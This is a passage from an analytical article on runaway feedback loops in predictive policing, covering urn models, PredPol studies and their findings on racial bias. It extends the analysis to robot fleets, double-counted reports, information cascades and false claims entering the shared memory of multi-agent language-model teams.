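Most police records also include reported incidents, such as emergency calls from both areas. Suppose reports have weight *w* in the records and discoveries have weight 1 − *w*. If *x* is the share of visits to A, an average day adds λ_A[*w* + (1 − *w*)*x*] to A's records and λ_B[*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)] to B's. *x* stops changing when it equals A's share of the new records.

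For the two busiest Oakland areas and equal weights, this condition is

*x* = 3.69(1 + *x*) / [3.69(1 + *x*) + 2.82(2 − *x*)],

or 0.87*x*² + 5.64*x* − 3.69 = 0. Its only solution between 0 and 1 is 0.599. The first area receives 59.9% of visits in the long run, against a true share of 56.7%. Solving the same condition for other weights shows how quickly reports reduce the distortion.

| Weight of reported incidents | Long-run share of visits to the first area |
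|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 25% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% (the true share) |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove the distortion entirely. When reports and discovered incidents have equal weight, about three points of distortion remain, far less than when discovered incidents are used alone and all visits end up in one area. For areas with rates of 10% and 11%, the second would receive 53.6% of visits instead of 52.4%.

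In principle, reports also end lock-in between equal areas. Pemantle describes an urn in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. That single ball is enough to bring each colour's share to one half eventually, but this can again take too long to matter. Halving the average error in this urn would require about 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many balls. Where reports have a weight of 10%, the records must grow about 45-fold to halve the error. With equal weights, less than threefold growth is enough.

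All of this assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally often. If the areas are equally dangerous but people in B report half as often, perhaps because they distrust the police, A receives two-thirds of the visits in the long run, whatever positive weight the reports have. Using the reports removes the effect of past patrols but makes the split depend on how often residents report crime.

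The urn is much simpler than real prediction software, so Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with PredPol, a commercial system that assumes each crime raises the risk of more crimes nearby, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. They simulated one year 300 times. When PredPol used only discovered incidents, its predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the true share. PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reports. They also tested a correction that discards some of the discovered incidents from heavily visited areas.

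### What pooling changes

The urn model has one officer, but it can also describe a fleet. The following comparison is derived from the model and is not a result in Ensign and colleagues' paper. There are 100 agents and two equally dangerous areas. Agents discover an incident on every visit, and each urn starts with one ball of each colour.

| Arrangement | Typical spread of one agent's long-run share | Typical spread of the whole fleet's share |
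|---|---|---|
| 100 separate urns | 29 points | 3 points |
| One shared urn, updated after each visit | 29 points | 29 points |
| One shared urn, updated after all 100 agents have moved | 6 points | 6 points |

The spreads are standard deviations around one half. With separate urns, many agents develop a strong preference for one area, but these preferences differ and largely cancel out. If the agents take turns and update a shared urn after every visit, the first few visits influence all later ones, and the fleet's overall preference can end anywhere from 0 to 1.

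When all 100 agents move before the update, each chooses while the urn is still even. Usually close to 50 of them go to A, so the urn then holds 102 balls and A's share is close to one half. This first round contributes a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The second contributes 2.5 and the third 1.7, because each round adds 100 visits to a fuller urn. Adding the variances from all the rounds gives a total standard deviation of 6.3 points. By this calculation, the harm comes from the speed of the updates, since both shared urns pool the same kind of evidence.

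Chen and Kuba (2011), in *On generalized Pólya urn models*, analysed a close relative of the third arrangement, in which someone draws several balls before each update. They draw the balls without replacement, and the urn must start with at least as many balls as they take in each draw. The average share again stays at its starting value, but the limit no longer follows a beta distribution.

Updating in rounds instead of after every visit reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove bias in the starting records. If the shared urn starts with six records for A and two for B, A's long-run share averages 75% under either schedule. Updating after every visit gives a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, which leaves B a 6% chance of ending with the larger share. Updating after every 100 visits cuts the standard deviation to about 5 points and B's chance to almost zero. A company that starts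 its fleet on skewed records will therefore reproduce the skew more reliably by updating in rounds. Rounds also don't prevent a runaway where the rates differ, because B still receives more than its current share of new balls on average.

Partial sharing has a different effect. In the model from *Fluctuation Theorems for Synchronization of Interacting Pólya's urns* (Crimaldi, Dai Pra and Minelli, 2014), each agent keeps its own urn but chooses partly by the average of all the urns. If the average has any weight, all the urns converge to the same random share of each colour. With 100 urns that start with one ball of each colour and update simultaneously, the standard deviation of that common share is about 3 percentage points, whatever the weight. Sharing therefore adds almost nothing to the fleet's overall imbalance in this model, but it removes the differences between agents that might have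 alerted someone to a mistake. Weak sharing does this slowly. If the average has a weight of 10%, the gaps between urns halve only when the number of visits grows about a thousandfold.

Software fleets tend to have the riskiest arrangement by default, because a shared memory like the one Margalit and colleagues tested passes on new entries almost immediately. The second agent will act on what the first one found unless the agents start together or an engineer holds entries back until a round is complete.

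### When agents go only to the top of the list

In the urn model, the officer visits each area in proportion to its records. Common practice concentrates visits more. Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol's users as sending officers each day to the areas with the highest predictions, and *FairSense* (2025), a study of long-term fairness in software, simulates a department that sends extra police to the 50 highest-ranked locations. If one officer covers two equal areas and only the incidents the officer discovers are recorded, the first incident under such a rule puts one area ahead by a single record, and the officer never visits the other area again.

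Less extreme rules can have the same result. Suppose the officer draws three balls, returning each before drawing the next, and follows the majority. If area A holds 60% of the balls, it gets 65% of the visits. Pemantle shows that an even split is unstable under this rule and that one area eventually gets all the visits, even though the areas are equal.

*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews the general theory, in which the chance of visiting an area can be any function of its current share. The share tends to rise when that chance is above it and fall when the chance is below it. In one example, the officer follows the majority of three balls drawn from the urn with probability *p* and otherwise does the opposite. If the areas are equal, visits return to an even split for *p* up to 5/6. Above that threshold, the department settles on a lopsided split, about 85 to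 15 at *p* = 0.9. Occasional visits against the evidence may therefore be too few to restore balance, although they do keep the neglected area's share from falling to zero.

Limiting patrols to a fixed number of hotspots can also concentrate police by itself. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to an earlier simulation by Chapman and colleagues that sent police only to the ten top-ranked regions. Ten regions would have received all the officers even if the software had rated every region the same.

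### Unequal detection and crowded patrols

The urn is updated by discovered incidents, so more crime and easier detection have the same effect on it. Suppose an offence occurs during one visit in five in both areas. In A people deal drugs indoors and officers notice half the offences, while in B some dealing happens on the street and officers notice 55%. The discovery rates are then 10% and 11%, and the urn sends a growing share of visits to B exactly as before, even though the crime rates are equal.

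The model also assumes that twice as many visits produce twice as many discoveries. Semsar and colleagues used a different rule in their simulation of Baltimore. Each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so *k* officers detect it with probability 1 − 0.5^*k*. One officer detects half the crimes, two detect 75% and three 87.5%. If one of two equally dangerous areas has six officers and the other has four, the officers detect 98% and 94% of the crimes. The new records then split 51 to 49, which pushes the patrols back towards equality.

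This protection depends on having plenty of officers. In one of Semsar and colleagues' examples, with 40 officers for the whole city and residents reporting 40% of crimes, patrols were more concentrated after 300 days than on the first day. When most areas have one officer or none, an extra patrol finds nearly as much crime as the one before, as in the urn model.

### More than two areas

Real cities have hundreds of areas, and the mathematics extends to them. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) proves that such urns converge with any finite number of colours and with random additions. If one area has the highest discovery rate, it eventually receives all the visits, but with more areas it starts from a smaller share. An area with a rate of 11% among nine others at 10% starts with a tenth of the visits, and on the average path the records of the other nine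 must grow 3.5 billion-fold before it receives half the visits.

Chance matters more in the meantime. With ten identical areas and one starting record each, the most visited area ends with an average of 29% of visits, and the least visited with 1%. A map of those records would appear to show a serious hotspot and a very safe district.

### Counts without visits

Ensign and colleagues assume that the department counts only incidents. If it also counted its visits, as the robots that shared full counts did, it would see that six incidents in 300 visits is the same rate as two in 100.

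Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a similar step for the memories of software agents. Each memory has two counters, one for the successful tasks in which an agent retrieved it and one for the failed tasks. Simsek proves that the memory's success rate converges to the true rate under several conditions, including that the agent always has some minimum chance of retrieving it. In a simulation with 100 memories and 10,000 tasks, the ranking by success rate correlated at 0.89 with the memories' real usefulness. In the setting Simsek tested, letting the scores influence retrieval did not lead the system to retrieve only a few memories.

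A rate per visit is not enough if the visits differ in kind. When Simsek's agents retrieved certain memories mainly for hard tasks, the failures counted against those memories, and the correlation with usefulness fell to about −0.33. A patrol fleet would have the same problem with a district that officers visit only on Saturday nights.

### Whether patrols should be proportional to crime

Ensign and colleagues judge the urn against a goal they call effective policing, in which each area's share of the police equals its share of the crime. They justify this goal with the special case where there are exactly enough officers to stop every crime, because dividing them this way would then stop every crime.

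Departments rarely have that many officers, and different goals call for different allocations. If the aim is to discover the most incidents, and each visit to B discovers slightly more than a visit to A, the best policy is to send everyone to B, as the runaway urn does. With rates of 10% and 11%, this discovers only one more incident per 210 visits than a proportional split, and with equal rates it discovers no more. Meanwhile, the people of B bear every stop and search, and the department learns nothing more about A.

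Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, propose a different standard of fairness, under which two people who commit the same crime in different districts should have about the same chance of arrest. The allocation of officers that meets this standard depends on how officers find offenders. Suppose district A has 30,000 residents, including 300 offenders, and district B has 10,000, including 200 offenders. The department has 100 officers, and each can stop one person. If the department assigns officers in proportion to crime, it sends 60 to A and 40 to B.

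If the officers can identify offenders perfectly, they catch 20% of them in each district, and the proportional split is fair by this standard. If they stop people at random, an offender's chance of being caught is 0.2% in A and 0.4% in B, and innocent residents of B are also twice as likely to be stopped as those of A. Equal treatment would then require splitting the officers by population, 75 to 25, whatever the crime rates. Elzayn and colleagues treat these cases as extremes, with real policing somewhere between them. A department could therefore learn the true crime rates, avoid both lock-in and runaway amplification, and still divide its patrols unfairly.

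## What studies of predictive policing found

In the urn model, the officer always follows the records in choosing where to go, and each visit can add records that would not otherwise exist. Police forces vary widely in how far they meet these two conditions. Researchers have looked for the loop in simulations based on American, Colombian and English data, in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, and in the predictions that dozens of American police agencies received. Nearly all of this work concerns PredPol, which academics at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011.

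### How PredPol ranks places

PredPol divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet, each about the size of a city block. For every shift it estimates a crime rate for each box and marks the highest-ranked boxes on a map for officers. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the rate in box *n* at time *t* as

λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

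where the sum covers the crimes already recorded in that box, at times *t*ᵢ. The first term, μₙ, is the box's steady background rate. Each recorded crime immediately adds θω to the rate, and the addition then fades at a speed set by ω. Over all later time, one crime adds θ expected crimes.

Suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary raises a box's rate from its background level of 0.02 crimes a day to 0.05, above the constant 0.04 of a neighbouring box. If nothing else happens, the rate falls back below the neighbour's after about four days. If an officer who goes there in those four days records another offence, the rate jumps again and the box stays on the map. Whether this is a feedback loop depends on the offence, because a drug deal might have gone unrecorded without the officer, but a burglary victim would probably have called the police anyway.

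### Records that misstate where crime happens

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug offences in Oakland because a 2011 national health survey provided an estimate of drug use independent of police data. They combined the survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas, as in the rest of the city.

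Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

Oakland did not use PredPol. The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, also objected in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* (2016) that the product did not predict drug crimes, because these "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". Some customers ignored the company's advice. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed leaked PredPol data with Gizmodo and found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald answered that police agencies decide for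 themselves how to use the software.

Lum responded to the objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data included reports of drug crime that led to no arrest, so it resembled PredPol's usual input more than critics had assumed. About 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes, though people do not always take drugs at home. Lum's main argument was that any police records, whether of arrests or residents' reports, cover some neighbourhoods better than others.

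PredPol's defence rested on residents' reports. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested that defence by simulating a version of the software that learned only from victims' reports. The simulation used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in the 19 urban districts of Bogotá. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in half a year, and 13% to 33% of those victims had told the police.

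The district of Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate, 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. In Kennedy, 13% of residents had been victims, and 28% of those victims had reported it. Multiplying these rates by the two populations gives Kennedy about 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén, but 3.4 times as many who went to the police.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime on a grid of one-kilometre squares. They used PredPol's formula to train one model on all crimes and another on reported crimes only, and had each choose 50 hotspots a day for 189 days. Across 50 runs, the model trained on reported crimes chose 20.4% as many hotspots as there really were in Usaquén and 126.1% as many in Kennedy. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model chose it. A simple moving average of past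 crimes made similar errors, so the distortion came from the reports rather than PredPol's formula.

The errors did not follow wealth. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's richest districts, would have had too few patrols, while working-class Kennedy would have had too many. The pattern could differ in other cities.

Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hotspots in each district closer to the truth, but the hotspots were often in the wrong squares. Where victims report 13% of crimes, a square with four crimes has a 57% chance of producing no reports, which leaves its corrected count at zero. A square with one crime that happens to be reported gets a corrected count of 7.7. A better correction would need the reporting rate of every square, which would require a representative survey in each of hundreds of small areas. Surveys also usually record where victims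 live, which may not be where the crime took place.

A newer approach is to look for gaps in the crime records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares areas with similar patterns of recorded crime to find those where reporting diverges. The paper cautions that a divergence is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records.

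The Bogotá simulation had no feedback loop because its patrols neither discovered nor prevented crimes. The misallocation therefore stayed roughly the same size throughout. The simulation corresponds to the urn model that updates only on reports.

### When patrols add to the records

Lum and Isaac added a feedback loop in a second simulation. Whenever the software targeted a place in Oakland, they increased the number of crimes observed there that day by 20% and included the extra crimes in the next day's data. The gap in predicted rates between targeted places and the rest then grew wider than it did without the extra crimes. The 20% was an assumption about how officers behave, so the simulation shows the effect of extra discoveries but not how many there are. The loop is also weaker than the one in the urn model, where an area that the officer stops visiting records no crime. In the Oakland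 simulation, a place targeted every day would end up with 1.2 times its original records.

The starting records in Oakland were already skewed. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, asked whether a loop could begin without that skew. They scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 equally dangerous cells and assumed that the police would record about 30% of crimes anywhere, but the simulated police recorded a larger share where PredPol predicted more crime. The team could see the loop by day 10, and by day 48 the cells had separated into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one.

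The rule for sending police helps explain this result. A cell got the largest increase in recording if its prediction was at least two standard deviations above the average, however small that gap was in actual crimes. If the predictions for 1,600 identical cells followed a bell curve, about 36 cells would pass this mark by chance. The simulation therefore always sent heavy patrols somewhere, even when the predictions barely differed between cells.

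Several changes removed or weakened the loop. When patrols added little to a high background rate of recording, the two groups did not form. When Chapman and colleagues stopped patrols from affecting the records, PredPol correctly treated the random crimes as background. The software therefore produced the loop only when patrols changed its data. Semsar and colleagues make the same point. Their objection, mentioned earlier, that police went to only ten regions does not match the published method, in which recording rises gradually with the prediction.

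The amount of crime mattered too. One run had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every cell. Chapman and colleagues also tried a realistic crime profile, which they call Kent-like although it comes from the London borough of Hackney. This profile had few crimes per cell, so the loop was weaker, but recorded crime also had little relation to true crime. They describe this result as inconclusive, and it leaves open whether the loop would appear at the crime levels of an ordinary English town.

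### When patrols reduce crime

These simulations leave out deterrence, which is the purpose of the patrols. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measured what happened inside PredPol boxes in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes the software used for its daytime map. Officers then received new boxes, but PredPol kept calculating boxes under the old settings in the background. Jabri could therefore compare the boxes shown to officers before the change with those the old settings would have produced after it. The two groups had similar predicted risk, but officers were told to patrol only the first.

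Serious property and violent crime fell by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, nearly a third of the usual 9.3. It also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, so the patrols had not simply moved crime into them. But calls about gunfire rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 boxes from a base of 0.5, perhaps because more people were there to hear and report it. Traffic incidents also rose, by about 0.8 from a base of 1.7, although the evidence for this was weaker.

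The direction of the loop therefore depends on which crimes the software counts. If patrols prevent burglaries and the software learns from burglaries, a patrolled box looks safer and drops off the map. This works against a runaway loop, though Akpinar and colleagues warn that it could also pull patrols from places where they are succeeding. If the software learns from offences that officers discover, such as traffic violations, a patrolled box looks more dangerous and stays on the map. In Jabri's jurisdiction, the software used calls about gunfire but not traffic incidents.

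Jabri also found that the effects differed by race. In and around the boxes, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. In traffic incidents, arrests of Black people appeared to rise. A map could therefore reduce crime in an area while widening the racial gap in arrests there. Jabri had no record of where officers went, so these are the effects of putting a box on the map, whether or not anyone patrolled it. The findings come from a draft on one jurisdiction.

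### Compared with the methods it replaced

Police chose hotspots long before PredPol, so a department considering buying the software needs to know how it compares with those older methods. Among these studies, the only randomised evidence on racial bias comes from Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received maps with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. Each day a random draw decided whether the boxes came from the algorithm or from a police analyst, and officers did not know which. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

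Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared who was arrested on analyst days and on algorithm days. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to create PredPol, so they were evaluating their own method. Across the three divisions, there were about 5,500 arrests on analyst days and 5,300 on algorithm days, after an adjustment for one division's unequal number of days. The shares of arrested people who were Black, Latino or white did not differ significantly between analyst and algorithm days.

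Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days.

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes also contained two to three times as many reported crimes, so the number of arrests per crime stayed about the same or fell. The racial shares of arrests did not differ significantly either, but there were fewer than 500 arrests to compare. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. With so few arrests, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 4 points lower under the algorithm to 17 points higher, so the trial rules out a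 very large increase in bias but not a moderate one.

The human analysts used for comparison may themselves have made biased choices. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not address whether the arrests were fair, and they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest.

Semsar and colleagues compared predictive policing with ordinary hot-spot policing in a longer run of their Baltimore simulation, which used real crimes and covered 300 days from 1 January 2019. They used PredPol for predictive policing and kernel density estimation for hot-spot policing. Kernel density estimation places a smooth hump over each past crime and adds up the humps to make a map. One version used the past month of crime and the other started with a year's worth. The team ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes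 or only aggravated assaults, and discovered incidents with or without residents' reports.

On average, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in six it came closest to giving Black and white neighbourhoods the same ratio of police to crime. Its lead shrank with time, and on the last day the hot-spot map that used a long history detected the most crime in six settings. The distribution of police between neighbourhoods became more unequal over the 300 days in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month map and in only three under the long-history map. The long history changed slowly, so each day's discoveries had less influence on where police went next. However, a map that uses a long history also retains any error in its starting records.

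Semsar and colleagues call a neighbourhood over-policed when its share of the police exceeds its share of the crime. The choice of crimes PredPol learned from could change whether Black or white neighbourhoods got most of the extra policing. When it learned from aggravated assaults, the most frequently over-policed neighbourhoods were Downtown and nine mostly Black ones, such as Sandtown-Winchester. When it learned from all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods over-policed most often were white, including Mount Vernon and Canton.

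The simulation treated Baltimore's database as a complete list of crimes and assumed that residents everywhere reported 40% of them, so it could not detect bias already in the records or unequal reporting like that found in Bogotá. Its simulated patrols also did not deter crime. The forecast that PredPol would eventually do worse extrapolates from trends within 300 days. Some of those trends reversed as crime shifted, so the distortion did not grow steadily as it does in the urn model.

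### Where the software sent officers

Researchers had needed simulations and trials partly because the company did not release its predictions. In 2020 and 2021, journalists downloaded millions of them from an unprotected storage site. The Markup's analysis covered 5.9 million predictions for 38 American police and sheriff's departments between February 2018 and January 2021.

In at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In at least 28, the least-targeted neighbourhoods were whiter. In at least 27, poorer households were over-represented in the most-targeted neighbourhoods. Across all neighbourhoods, the relationship was weaker. In the median jurisdiction, the correlation between predictions and population was 0.16 for Black residents and −0.26 for white residents, where 1 or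 −1 would be a perfect correlation.

PredPol's software flagged some places almost constantly. It predicted 3,276 assaults in 614 days at the Sweet Union Apartments, a public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas. The police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said the department had set up too many shifts and so received repeat predictions.

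MacDonald said the wider pattern arose because residents of the targeted areas reported more crime. The Markup could not test this explanation because it did not check whether the predicted crimes occurred. Its data show who lived in the targeted areas, but not whether the risk labels were accurate. A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders had already calculated that Latino residents of Indianapolis would receive two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company declined to adopt it, saying it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. Even fully accurate predictions would not settle this dispute over how to distribute patrols.

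The Markup also checked for the next step in the loop, more arrests on blocks with more predictions, and found only a weak relationship in the departments that supplied arrest data. One possible reason is that officers ignored the predictions, and a prediction that nobody acts on can't distort later records, even if it is biased. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, which may be incomplete, show officers responding to less than 2% of the predictions. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations.

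### Why the simulations and the trial can both be right

The simulations of Oakland and Baltimore contain feedback loops, and the Los Angeles trial found no added racial bias. These results conflict only if the studies tested the same thing.

| Study | What the software learned from | Effect of patrols on those records | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac, second simulation | Drug offences | 20% more, by assumption | 1 year |
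| Akpinar and colleagues | Simulated victim reports | None | 189 days |
| Chapman and colleagues | Simulated random crimes | A large increase | 48 days |
| Semsar and colleagues | Discovered crimes, with or without reports | An increase that levels off as officers are added | 300 days |
| Brantingham and colleagues | Reported burglary and car crime | Probably few extra records, some deterrence | 167 to 239 days in each division |
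| Jabri | Mostly serious crime, plus calls about gunfire | Fewer serious crimes, more gunfire calls | 9 months |

The type of crime accounts for much of the difference. Owners report stolen cars because they want them back, and a patrol in the next street does not create a second report. Lum and Isaac studied offences that officers choose whether to pursue. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their result might not hold for software that learned from such offences or from arrests.

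The trial's design would also have hidden a feedback loop. Officers switched at random between the algorithm's map and the analyst's, and crimes from both kinds of day went into the same police records. If algorithm days had slowly distorted those records, the distortion would have affected both maps. Comparing days can detect an immediate effect on arrests, but most of an effect that builds up over months would cancel out. Detecting the slower effect would require keeping some divisions on each method for the whole period, with separate records. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not examine where police became concentrated after long use.

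The studies also measured different outcomes. The trial compared the racial mix of arrests under two maps, while Lum and Isaac compared patrols with estimated drug use. An algorithm that copied the analysts' choices exactly would add no bias by the first measure, but it could still send far too many officers to West Oakland by the second.

The evidence for a strong feedback loop is therefore best where officers create the records, and weak for burglary and car theft. None of these studies followed a real police department for years to see whether its predictions had distorted its crime map. There is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but the size of its effect in practice is unknown.

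### What became of PredPol

Many departments dropped PredPol because it did not seem useful. Police in Richmond, California, did not renew their contract after crime rose by double digits, and officers in Burbank complained that they already knew how to do what the software recommended. When The Markup contacted the agencies in its data in 2021, 13 replied and 11 of those had stopped using PredPol. The police chief in Piscataway called it "a useless tool". A sergeant in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said his department did not need to pay to learn that a shopping plaza had a shoplifting problem.

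The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and acquired parts of its technology. Place-based prediction is still in use. Semsar and colleagues report that Baltimore's police have used predictive models since about 2018 without first evaluating their long-term effects on the city. The researchers recommend simulating any such system before police use it.

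### Which conditions a fleet shares

A fleet of robots or software agents resembles the Oakland simulation more than the Los Angeles trial in that its records are mostly discovered incidents. Delivery robots, for example, learn about theft mainly from their own trips, since residents have little reason to tell a delivery company about a burglary. If the company buys outside reports, such as calls to a crime hotline, it also faces the problem seen in Bogotá, where the districts with the most reports were not always those with the most crime.

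Robots also follow their software more consistently than the officers in Plainfield did. Routing software applies a penalty on district B to every trip, and no experienced driver is there to overrule it. Police departments accidentally weakened the feedback loop by ignoring their software, but a fleet has no similar protection unless its designers add one.

Police patrols can deter crime, making an area look safer. Delivery robots have little deterrent effect, and a robot full of food gives a thief something to steal. More visits would probably lead to more incidents in total, even if the risk on each visit stayed the same.

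The growing concentration in the Baltimore simulation is a guide to security robots or fraud investigators but a poor one to deliveries, because couriers avoid a labelled district. None of the policing studies directly tested the lock-in that avoidance causes, since police still receive calls from places they rarely patrol.

Fleets have better records of their own movements than police departments do. The Markup asked departments when officers had visited each box and for how long, and nearly all refused to provide the data or no longer had it. A robot logs every trip automatically, so its owner can calculate incidents per visit if the shared store keeps those logs.

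## When copies of one report are counted as separate evidence

A fleet that logs every trip can still count one incident several times. If four robots avoid district B because of Robot 7's entry and each add "rerouted, B high risk", the store holds five entries against B, all based on Robot 7's observations.

### Independent support

Two reports are independent evidence for a claim if someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one report to help predict the other. Reports from two robots that visit B on different days and look for themselves are nearly independent. A report that one robot copies from another is not independent, because the robot would have written the same line whether or not B was dangerous.

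Suppose that a gang targets robots in 2% of districts, and that a robot is three times as likely to report a gang in those districts as elsewhere. One report triples the odds of a gang from 2 to 98, which raises the probability from 2% to 5.8%. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243 and raise the probability to 83%. If the last four are copies of the first, the probability stays at 5.8%, but software that counts all five as independent would calculate 83%.

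A reader often can't tell which reports are copies, but even a modest chance of copying should lower the total. Suppose a robot reports a gang on 60% of visits where there is one and on 20% where there is none. Each of the four later robots copies the first report with probability *c* and otherwise checks for itself. Each later report then multiplies the odds by

[*c* + 0.6(1 − *c*)] / [*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*)].

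| Chance that each later robot copied | Probability of a gang after five reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 25% | 36% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 7% |
| 100% | 5.8% |

Reports can also share an error when nobody has copied anything. Five robots with the same faulty camera software might all mistake a person waving for an attack, and their five reports would provide little more evidence than one.

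### Information cascades

People can end up copying one another even when everyone reasons well. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gave the example of 100 diners who choose in turn between restaurants A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Suppose that 99 tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A chooses first and goes there. The second diner can infer that tip from the choice. It cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% chance and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true for everyone after that, and all 100 eat at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

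In the same year, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named this an informational cascade. It begins when people do best to follow those before them, whatever their own information. In the simplest version of the model, two options are equally likely to be right, and people choose in order, seeing earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. If the first two people choose the same option, the third follows them, and so does everyone after that. When each person's evidence is right with probability *p*, the chance that the group ends up in the wrong cascade is

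(2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

If each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, it is three times as likely to favour the right option as the wrong one, the same ratio as in the robots' reports. The chance of a wrong cascade is then 19%, however many people take part. If people shared their evidence instead, the majority view of 25 people would be wrong about 0.3% of the time.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) lists cases that resemble risk labels. Patients have turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. Employers have treated a period of unemployment as a sign that other employers rejected the applicant. In both cases the later decision-maker sees a refusal but not the reason for it.

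People in a cascade become less certain than people who double count. In the model, a careful observer who sees the first two people choose the same option thinks that option has an 81% chance of being right. The observer's estimate is still 81% after 1,000 more people have followed, because their choices contain no new information. Someone who counted ten identical choices as ten separate pieces of evidence would reach 99.998%. Two contrary reports would change the careful observer's mind, while the double counter would need 11.

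This is why real cascades break easily. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that public evidence weaker than one person's private evidence can end a cascade that millions have joined, because the cascade rests on the evidence of only one or two people. For 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time, the chance of ending in the right cascade rises from 81% to 86% with an average of one piece of public evidence, and to 98% with an average of ten. A latecomer with better information can also break a cascade.

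Someone who ignores the crowd can also stop a wrong cascade. If Banerjee's second diner had followed her own tip, the third would have learned of it and chosen the same restaurant as her, and so would everyone after. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) says that people who act on their private evidence alone have a similar effect, because their choices reveal that evidence to those who come later. It adds that wrong cascades do not form if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong.

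Robots that share a store of bare labels are in much the same situation as the diners. If their planning software also adds up the labels, its estimate becomes as certain as the double counter's, and a few uneventful visits to B will not change the route it plans.

### Six agents and one memory

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how false claims enter a shared memory and what happens next. They ran teams of six language-model agents for six rounds. In each round, agents received documents, read the shared memory and proposed one-sentence claims. An admission policy then decided which claims entered the memory, where all six agents could read them from the next round. At the end, a separate reader answered a question using only the memory.

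All the content was fictional, so the researchers knew which claims were true and which documents were copies. In one scenario, two agents received conflicting reports about who had become head of a county board. Two rounds later, another agent received an official record that confirmed the true name.

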